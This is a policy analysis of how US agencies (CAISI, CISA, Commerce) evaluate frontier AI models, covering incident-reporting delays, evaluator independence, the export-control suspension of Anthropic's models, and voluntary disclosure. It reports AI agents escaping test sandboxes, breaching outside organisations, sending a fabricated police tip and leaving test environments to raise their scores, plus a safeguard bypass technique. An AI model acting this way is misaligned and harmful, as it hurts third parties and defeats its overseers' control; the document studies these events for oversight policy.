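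The public record therefore shows that Australia knew from that date, but not whether American agencies did. Australian officials may have told their American counterparts, with whom they share intelligence. OpenAI may also have told CAISI privately under its testing agreement. Private reports are also possible in the other two cases, so the gaps in the table don't prove that the companies kept silent.

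The visa applications are the clearest case of a developer telling a US agency about such an event. A State Department official said that Anthropic had informed the department of 19 applications from August and one from May. Clayton said the government "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repetition. But the published accounts don't give the date Anthropic informed the department, so outsiders can't tell how long the department went without knowing.

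Other delays were about as long. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. TechRadar reports both figures.

### What earlier reports could have changed

The October practices came too late for any of these cases, but the dates give some idea of what a developer could have achieved by following only the advice on reporting.

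In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out about the event, depending on when in August it did so. It then took the remaining 10 to 40 of the 84 days to tell Australia, and may have spent some of them confirming what had happened. An immediate report would therefore have shortened the delay by at most 40 days, and better monitoring could have eliminated the rest.

Those 40 days could still have mattered because, according to TechRadar, organisations often delete their security logs after 90 days. If the Australian agency did so, a notice on day 84 left it six days to save the earliest records of the breach, rather than the 46 it would have had if notified on day 44. Without the logs, the agency would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

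A duty to report would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner, because Hugging Face knew about the attack before the developer knew that the developer was responsible.

Nobody knows how many events developers have missed. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and the Mitiga executive counts more than 80. Johnson reports that researchers at the companies have said hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. These larger figures are guesses, but the researchers know how limited the monitoring was. If there were 1,000 escapes, the Mitiga executive's count would cover about 8% of them.

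Public records can't fill the gap. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The same article says that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The database may count a group of similar cases as one incident, which would explain some of the difference. Either way, the number of listed incidents depends mostly on who looked for them and what they chose to publish, so it is a poor measure of the danger.

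Prompt reports are most useful for protecting the next potential victim. Suppose Anthropic had discovered the first of its breaches in April and told CAISI at once. CAISI could have warned other developers to check whether their test machines were really cut off from the internet. OpenAI would have had at least seven weeks to check its machines before its agent reached the Medicare portal, and longer before the attack on Hugging Face. The warning might not have prevented either event, since a different weakness may have been to blame. But it would have taken very little effort and given every developer a reason to search its records for similar behaviour.

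Near-misses can provide the same warning before anyone is harmed. But companies have less reason to report them, because usually no outsider knows that anything happened. A developer that reports a near-miss voluntarily may also attract unwelcome attention. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. A subpoena can force a company to hand over what it knows, but only once an investigator has reason to ask.

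Reports are also more useful if they can be compared. Eurasia Review's article proposes a common record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the effects and how the operator contained it. With such records, CAISI might notice that agents from three companies had all left their test environments to get a better score, which it couldn't learn from three separate letters describing "unexpected behaviour".

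NIST had not settled on a common form for AI incident reports by November. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it planned to study what these reports should contain and to revise its main guide to handling incidents, possibly adding a section on malfunctions and unintended actions.

Victims' reports could help developers too. Hugging Face published news of the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own test. If CISA routinely sent the technical signs of such attacks to every company testing hacking agents, a developer could search its network records for a match within hours. In July, this might have let OpenAI learn a few days sooner that the attackers were its own agents.

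## The evaluators' staff, money and independence

Early access to a model, or a report about an agent that broke out of its test, is useful only if someone in the government has the time and skill to study it. In 2026, CAISI and CISA were both short of staff, and the White House was becoming more involved in CAISI's work.

An independent evaluator, as the term is used here, meets four conditions:

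- It chooses its own tests.
- It has the people and computers to run them.
- It can publish the results.
- It does not answer to anyone who gains from a particular result.

Few evaluators meet all four. A private firm that tests models for their developers may have excellent staff, but the developers can limit its access or stop using it, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out. A government centre doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it answers to officials who may want American companies to do well.

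### CAISI's money and people

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two budget comparisons imply similar British budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million.

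If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's regular funding of $10 million a year would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Those 40 people would have to evaluate American and Chinese models in biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and also write guidance.

Computing costs are modest for some tests, including the British cyber range. Expert time is harder to find, especially for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, so a tester has to examine every step.

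Transformer says CAISI's small team is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). But Transformer also notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

That is weak evidence that money matters. CAISI may have spent its time measuring what the models could do rather than attacking their safeguards, or the companies may have left out its findings. In 2025 CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, which shows that it can find serious flaws when it has time.

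A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the Appropriations Committee's ceiling allows. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

The smaller bill's other main provision would write CAISI's responsibilities into law. At present the administration can reduce them without asking Congress, so this provision may do more for the centre's independence than the extra money would.

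### Three leaders in a year

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Some officials thought the dispute was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

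A reasonable objection to appointing someone who recently worked for a company that the centre tests is that he might favour his old colleagues, or appear to. But the Commerce Department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, and it could have kept him away from Anthropic's models.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. A part-time director has less time to argue with a developer that wants a shorter test or an official who dislikes the result. Any permanent director will know that the White House removed a predecessor within a week, and could become cautious even if nobody ever asks for a change to a report.

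CAISI's other duties also make it harder for the centre to meet the fourth condition. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was to support the spread of AI through the American economy, and the second was to shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. These goals give the centre some interest in finding that American models are safe to buy.

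### Who chooses the tests

CAISI does best on the first condition. It can run any test on a model that anyone can download, and it is adding tests that developers haven't seen. In October, the data company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. The questions test knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the company keeps the questions private because models learn from widely distributed tests.

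CAISI's freedom to test an unreleased American model depends on the developer, which can decline a particular test. The centre also has no control over the classified test for covered frontier models, since the NSA decides which models qualify. In June, a presidential memorandum on national security mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times.

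### The halt in published evaluations

About a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally and that the White House had made it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer confirms that the announcement disappeared and says the Commerce Department gave no explanation.

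The halt was either short or partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

News reports in November that suggested CAISI had stopped publishing originated with an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, which PBS News carried on 8 November. The story says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. Readers could easily infer that CAISI had published nothing since August, but the story does not say so.

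NIST's website largely supports a narrower claim, that CAISI had apparently published no new evaluation since July and updated no old one since August. In mid-August the newest CAISI evaluation on NIST's list was the one of Kimi K3, which the two institutes had updated on 12 August. No later CAISI evaluation of a model is known.

However, the website does not list every evaluation. In late November, the news section of the centre's page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment but not the later one of Kimi K3, so a newer evaluation could also be missing.

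It is wrong to say that CAISI stopped publishing altogether. It kept issuing guidance, which tells people how to test models or handle incidents but doesn't report how any particular model performed:

- On 16 October it published practices for control incidents with the NSA and CISA.
- On 2 November NIST announced a report on its May workshop about AI incidents, which had drawn more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). This came from NIST's cybersecurity programme rather than from CAISI alone.
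- On 24 November CAISI published its draft on measuring uplift.

Guidance of this kind helps other testers, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether the latest model makes an attack more likely. Scale, a private company, did release results from DualChem, a test that the government had helped to build. It had tried the test on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly.

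Both evaluations that CAISI published after the June instruction were of Chinese models, which the administration doesn't want to protect. They therefore don't show that CAISI could publish an unwelcome result about an American company.

### How CISA measures up

CISA uses models to look for flaws, and the four conditions apply to that work too, although evaluating models is not its main role.

CISA seems to have had wide freedom to choose what to examine. When it received Claude Mythos Preview in June, the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly set no clear parameters for the model's use. CISA also has less reason than CAISI to worry about upsetting a developer, because finding many flaws in government code with Mythos would embarrass the agencies that run the code and make Anthropic look good.

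CISA's difficulty is a shortage of staff. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by the spring, and about 60% of its staff were on furlough in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos. With so few people at work, it would struggle to examine a new model even if it received one immediately. It also needs staff to confirm flaws and help other agencies fix them.

CISA regularly publishes warnings and lists of exploited flaws, but it has not published the results of its audits with Mythos. Secrecy is reasonable until the flaws are fixed. After that, CISA could publish summary figures, such as how many serious flaws it found and how long agencies took to fix them.

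Like CAISI, CISA has lacked a permanent head. Nick Andersen was its acting director when he signed the Five Eyes warning in June. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. That is odd, because part of the task force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, which CISA works with every day.

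Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these choices present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

CISA may still have influence despite its absence from the announcement. It helped to write the incident practices that came out 12 days later, and the June order gave it a part in designing the classified test. But officials who run intelligence and military programmes may know little about what a small water utility can afford to fix, and if CISA isn't part of their discussions, someone has to remember to consult it.

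### CAISI's move towards the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns was forced out.

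In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described informal reporting to the White House. This is probably the same change. The word "informally" suggests that the formal transfer had not yet happened or had taken a looser form.

A White House official gave The Information a practical reason for the move, saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. There is good evidence of such problems. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer concludes that the results had little influence. If the people who decide about a model never see the tests, moving the testers closer to them is sensible. Some supporters also hope the move will bring the centre more money.

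The Associated Press reports that critics fear the White House could alter or withhold findings in deference to the technology industry. The administration wants American AI to dominate, so a finding that a leading American model was dangerous would be awkward for it.

There is more evidence of officials withholding CAISI's findings than of officials softening them. No public account describes officials changing a CAISI result, but a detailed account describes them stopping publication. It attributes the instruction to people who wanted security to count for more, not to friends of the industry. OpenAI took the other side and argued for preserving CAISI's power. A company may have its own reasons to support a tester it knows, but OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit well with the idea that the industry wanted the centre silenced.

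According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office has also declined to produce key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The documents are not test results, but the same office would now have a say over the people who produce those results.

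An evaluator can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. The UK AI Security Institute publishes results on American models even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Publishing is easier for the institute, however, because the leading developers it tests are not British.

### What evidence would decide between the two readings

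Both readings could be right, since the White House might use CAISI's findings better and also keep more of them secret. Each point therefore needs its own evidence.

If CISA received the next model like Mythos, or at least CAISI's results, within days instead of two months, coordination would have improved and the official explanation would look much stronger. The explanation would look weaker if the officials moved and CISA still waited for months. A permanent director and a larger budget would suggest that the White House wanted the centre to do more.

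Publication delays would be a fair test of whether assessments are being withheld. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. An assessment of an American model may take longer to publish, but if it were still unpublished months after the developer had made any repairs, that would suggest withholding. The original reason for the halt is already weaker, because officials wanted it to last while they carried out the June order, and they said on 3 August that the framework was complete.

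Outsiders could check whether CAISI softens its results by comparing them with the British institute's results for the same American models. A single small difference would mean little, since even one model's score can vary between official reports. But if CAISI's results were repeatedly milder on the same tests, and always for American companies, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

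That comparison works only if CAISI publishes. If it doesn't, the best evidence would be the drafts. Congress or an inspector general could compare what the technical staff wrote with what reached decision-makers, and ask who made each change. Removing the details of an unrepaired flaw would be ordinary caution, but the critics fear changes such as replacing "the model can take over a network" with "the model shows some relevant skills."

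## What the government can require of developers

CAISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, but the developer may have strong reasons to agree. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers. Other developers now have to consider that example when officials make requests.

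Cooperation can be free, pressured or compelled, depending on what would happen if the developer refused. A developer cooperates freely if it would lose little except goodwill by refusing. It cooperates under pressure if no law requires it to agree but it has good reason to fear that officials will use some other power against it. The government compels cooperation if refusing would break the law.

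### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told officials two days after the release that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

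The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order didn't apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

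Accounts of the preceding hours differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a Politico report, says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, then gave it 90 minutes. One official called the export controls "a last resort". A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable 5 a security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials complained about the safeguards without mentioning export law. Either way, officials went from seeking voluntary action to imposing export controls within about a day.

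NDTV names seven officials who took part in the talks, and none of them worked for NIST or CISA.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

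By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

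### Was the order justified?

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique gave users something close to a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known.

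The evidence published since then favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company tested at least eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and says all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, then CAISI's parent department ordered a suspension over defences that the department's own experts rated highly.

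Officials may not have known this on 12 June. If they believed a dangerous tool was available to the public, waiting a week for more tests could have seemed reckless. But they could have asked CAISI to give the same tasks to Fable 5 and a few older models, which would probably have taken a day or two. The results would have helped them decide whether they needed to stop anything.

Officials also had no agreed scale for judging such a report. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a way around safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can learn it. Anthropic says the June technique would score very low on the first point. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have judged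 the technique less harshly, but comparison with existing tools seems essential to any sensible scale.

### How export law reached a model

The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, limited only that order's own provisions on frontier models. Commerce acted instead under the Export Administration Regulations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

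The administration had just disclaimed licensing, but it formally imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The company needed the licence to serve foreigners, not to release a model. In practice, it couldn't refuse foreigners without refusing everyone, so it couldn't serve anyone without the licence. A company that already checked its customers' citizenship could have continued to serve Americans.

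The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, clearly receives the technology. But a customer of Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers over the internet, while the weights stay with Anthropic. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the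 regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy, so access might eventually give away the technology. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. He found the government's authority plausible for this reason, but he was writing before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

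In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote also suggests a gap in the law, because members would have had little reason to pass the bill if they thought existing law already covered such use.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a judge very little time to settle the question. Even a developer with a strong legal case would be unlikely to get a court's help within 90 minutes.

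If the government's reading is right, it can use this power on some models that the voluntary framework doesn't cover. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar one could restrict a model that a company used only internally. Such a directive would be much less useful against an open-weight model, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

Export law also doesn't give evaluators a right to access models or information about them. Commerce can forbid a developer from serving foreigners, but a letter of this kind doesn't require the developer to explain how it trained the model or hand over a version without safeguards. Anthropic agreed to new cooperation with the government because it wanted the order lifted.

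### What "voluntary" means after June

In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request, but said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI was under no order to comply, but Anthropic's models were still under export controls.

Suppose a 30-day review would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales, while a suspension would cost it $500 million. A developer that cared only about money should accept the review if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by more than ten percentage points. Officials can create this incentive without threatening anyone, as long as developers are unsure what officials will do.

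The calculation also shows why the June directive could discourage cooperation. Commerce suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, even though American and British evaluators had examined it before release. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, describes the model as "reviewed and cleared", although no agency had the power to clear it. If officials are as likely to suspend a model they have reviewed as one they haven't, a review gives the developer no protection, and pressure to cooperate works only if officials treat cooperative companies better.

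CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict a developer's model, so developers may also hesitate to tell CAISI about weaknesses in their safeguards. They may still do so because CAISI can help fix them. But a cautious lawyer would now want to know who else at Commerce will see the report, and a developer could easily decide to fix the flaw first and report it later.

The main cases fall on the scale as follows:

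| Case | Kind of cooperation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026 | Free | Meta stayed out until at least June with no known penalty |
| Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Free | No official is known to have demanded them, though Anthropic needed goodwill during its dispute with the Pentagon |
| Meta's talks about joining CAISI's testing, June 2026 | Under pressure | The government was pressing it to sign |
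| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compelled | Commerce issued a legal order |
| OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 | Under pressure | The White House asked while Anthropic's models were restricted |
| Anthropic's promises of 30 June | Under pressure | Anthropic negotiated while its models were restricted |
| Government review of GPT-6 Astra | Probably under pressure | Sam Altman called it optional, but OpenAI had seen what happened in June |
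| Companies' disclosure of discoveries about encryption | Apparently free | No demand is publicly known |

Cooperation under pressure can still be valuable. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that are a major advance in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to assign technical staff to help evaluators, provide computing power for government tests, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws. Several of these promises would help CAISI with its shortages of staff and money. But Anthropic can withdraw them, and an evaluator that relies on a company's staff and computers becomes less independent of that company.

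### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is not legally enforceable. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord is hard to place on the scale. The companies signed it after a summer in which several of their agents broke into other organisations, and some signatories may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. That pressure was weaker than what OpenAI faced in June, because no signatory is known to have had a product at immediate risk.

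On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for some of the work. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models;
- hire an external auditor for the same purpose;
- announce a process for introducing controls that would, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

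They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether the company is following the accord.

The schedule leaves little time for a serious audit. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month before the committee's target date. The committee could also meet on the day the minimum standards are due, when there would be almost no experience of how well they worked. A first meeting could still be useful if directors asked what the auditor had been allowed to see.

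CNA's account of the statement mentions no role for NIST or CISA in checking any of this. The auditor works for the company, and the committee is part of its board. Outsiders can confirm that a company has announced a process or hired a firm, but they can't tell from an announcement whether the controls would stop an agent.

The two agencies could contribute without new powers. They helped write the October practices on control incidents, which recommend, for example, that AI agents be unable to alter the records of their own actions. An auditor could test this by trying to make an agent alter its records. If all six companies asked their auditors to run the same checks and send the results to CAISI, the centre could compare them. Nothing in the published dates requires this, and each company could choose its own minimum standards instead.

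### What a law would give an evaluator

Congress could fill the gaps in CAISI's voluntary agreements by requiring a test before release. CAISI could then insist on a version without safeguards and enough time to examine the model a second time, and every developer the law covered would face the same delay.

Anthropic says it wants a law of this kind. Two days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also thought the government should be able to block a model if these tests showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, but wanted protection against political favouritism.

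The June directive gave the government the power Amodei had described but included few of the accompanying protections. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and no published standard specified what Anthropic had to fix. A statute could require officials to give reasons, rely on a test that others can repeat, and allow a quick appeal. It could also let officials suspend a model for a few days while evaluators check an urgent report.

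As of early December 2026, no federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. Proposals in Congress differ widely in what they would give an evaluator.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. As its title suggests, the bill is mainly about discrimination. An evaluation under it might show that a model treats job applicants unfairly, but CAISI would probably learn nothing from it about the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities.

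The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to what CAISI needs, since it would deal with security testing of frontier models as well as transparency. In July it was still a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its value to CAISI would depend on whether a developer could refuse testing and still release the model.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce a stronger legal case if it again tried to stop foreigners from using a model, but it would not help the government learn what the model can do. The AI Security and Innovation Act would mainly help with that learning, by giving CAISI more money and a basis in law, though neither would give CAISI the right to examine an unreleased model.

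States can also impose requirements on developers. California already requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has a law on audits.

These laws can require a developer to disclose information it would rather keep private, which CAISI's agreements can't guarantee. But a report to a state office reaches CAISI or CISA only if the state publishes it or passes it on. An audit may show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but CAISI would still need access to the model to find out how well it can hack.

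## Is voluntary sharing enough? The argument premise by premise

Without a federal testing law, the public's protection from a dangerous new model depends largely on what its developer chooses to tell the government. The argument that this is enough needs five premises:

1. Developers disclose what matters.
2. Agencies can check it.
3. It arrives while a decision is still open.
4. It reaches people who can act on it.
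5. A developer told of a serious problem changes its plans.

Voluntary sharing protects the public from this danger if all five premises hold. If one fails, the public has to rely on something else, such as the developer's own caution or attackers' lack of skill. The premises matter most for problems that are expensive to fix, because developers have good reason to fix cheap ones anyway.

### Developers disclose what matters

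In December 2026, AI companies told the NSA about discoveries in encryption that no official could have forced them to reveal. Economists have a more general reason for optimism about voluntary sharing, which is that under certain conditions, a company with bad news gives it away by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of this result, called unravelling, in 1981. Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, mainly discusses a salesman and a buyer, but he also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind.

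Suppose three developers have models with risks of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the most dangerous. An agency knows these three risk levels but not which developer has which. Every developer wants to look safe, and each can prove its model's true risk without expense or effort.

If all three stay silent, the agency can only assume that each has the average risk, 2. The developer with a risk of 1 does better by proving it. The agency then assumes an average of 2.5 for the remaining two, so the developer with a risk of 2 also gains by proving it. Only the developer with the highest risk stays silent, so the agency knows that its risk is 3.

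Milgrom's proof doesn't depend on the number of developers. A developer that can prove its true risk never has to accept a rating that is too harsh. If the agency's ratings are right on average and none is too harsh, none can be too lenient either.

The result needs strong conditions. Milgrom's salesman can withhold facts but can't misstate them. If the agency can't verify claims, all three developers will claim a risk of 1, and the agency will have no reason to believe any of them. It will again assume a risk of 2 for each, and the safest developer won't be able to show that it is safer.

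Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) add that the company must always have the information, and everyone must know that it does. AI developers often don't meet this condition, because they may never have tested for a particular danger. Suppose there are six developers, two at each risk level of 1, 2 and 3, and one of each pair has tested its model. The tested developers with risks of 1 and 2 publish their results. The tested developer with a risk of 3 stays silent, as do the three that haven't tested. The average risk of these four is (3 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4, or 2.25. The agency can't tell the developer with the bad result from those that never tested, so it will underestimate that developer's risk.

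*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews other reasons companies stay silent. If disclosure is costly, only companies with good enough results will bother. Even a cigarette maker with a less harmful product had reason to keep quiet, because talk of harm could put people off smoking altogether. Similarly, a developer whose model posed the least hacking risk of any on the market might hesitate to publish a comparison, because it could alarm Congress about all of the models.

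Officials may also not be suspicious enough when a developer stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some players chose whether to reveal a fact to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. CAISI deals with only a few developers and may never learn what a silent one knew, so it probably gets less feedback than those players needed.

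Officials can learn more from a developer's silence, even without a law, by asking every developer the same specific questions, such as whether it has tested a model against hospital software and what happened. A developer that hadn't tested would have to say so, and officials could treat a refusal to answer as a sign of bad results. This would make it harder for a developer with bad results to pass as one that hadn't tested, although it could still lie.

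### Agencies can check it

Checking a claim usually takes much less work than making the discovery, and an agency doesn't have to check every claim. Suppose a developer makes 20 claims about a model and four are false. If CAISI picks five at random and repeats the tests, it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one false claim. A developer that will need CAISI's trust again next year has good reason not to risk being caught.

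But a random check covers only what the developer has said, so it can't uncover a bad result that the developer left out. In his model, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. Agencies also can't repeat most tests without the model, and CISA got Claude Mythos Preview only about two months after Anthropic said it had briefed the agency.

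Selective reporting is easier when the evaluator is short of staff. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, and finds that the seller will present the most favourable ones. The buyer can allow for this but still won't know exactly how bad the rest are. An evaluator with a small team and one week is in much the same position if it lets the developer choose which results to discuss.

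One remedy is for developers to give CAISI a list of planned tests before running them, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. CAISI would then notice if a result were missing. The list wouldn't reveal dangers that a developer's staff found by accident, but it would address the most common way of making a model look safer than it is, which is leaving out bad results. A developer could agree to this voluntarily and still stop providing lists just before its first embarrassing result, but CAISI would notice that it had stopped.

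Agencies also make mistakes, and independent assessors would give a developer some protection against a badly designed government test. That could make companies more willing to take part. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed such assessors and compares its proposal with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services.

### It arrives while a decision is still open

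Developers have a selfish reason to share early. If a warning comes before launch, they can retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards without disrupting customers who have built products on it.

However, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and it may be slow to report others. OpenAI told Australia about an agent's intrusion into a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Better monitoring would speed up such reports, but it wouldn't stop a developer from launching a model before an agency had finished testing it.

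The developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release, so the premise is much more plausible for closed models than for open-weight ones. It would be stronger for both if developers agreed to a minimum testing period that restarted after any major change to the model.

### It reaches people who can act

A private channel can be enough. If a developer tells CISA's director that a model can break into a common type of hospital server, the director can warn hospitals without publishing anything about the model. The developer will probably also speak more freely to one official than in public.

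But each group needs different information. The developer's engineers need a working example of the problem, CISA needs to know which systems are at risk, and a hospital needs to know what to disconnect. A finding that stays in one office may help none of them. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments weakened this premise for everyone outside the government.

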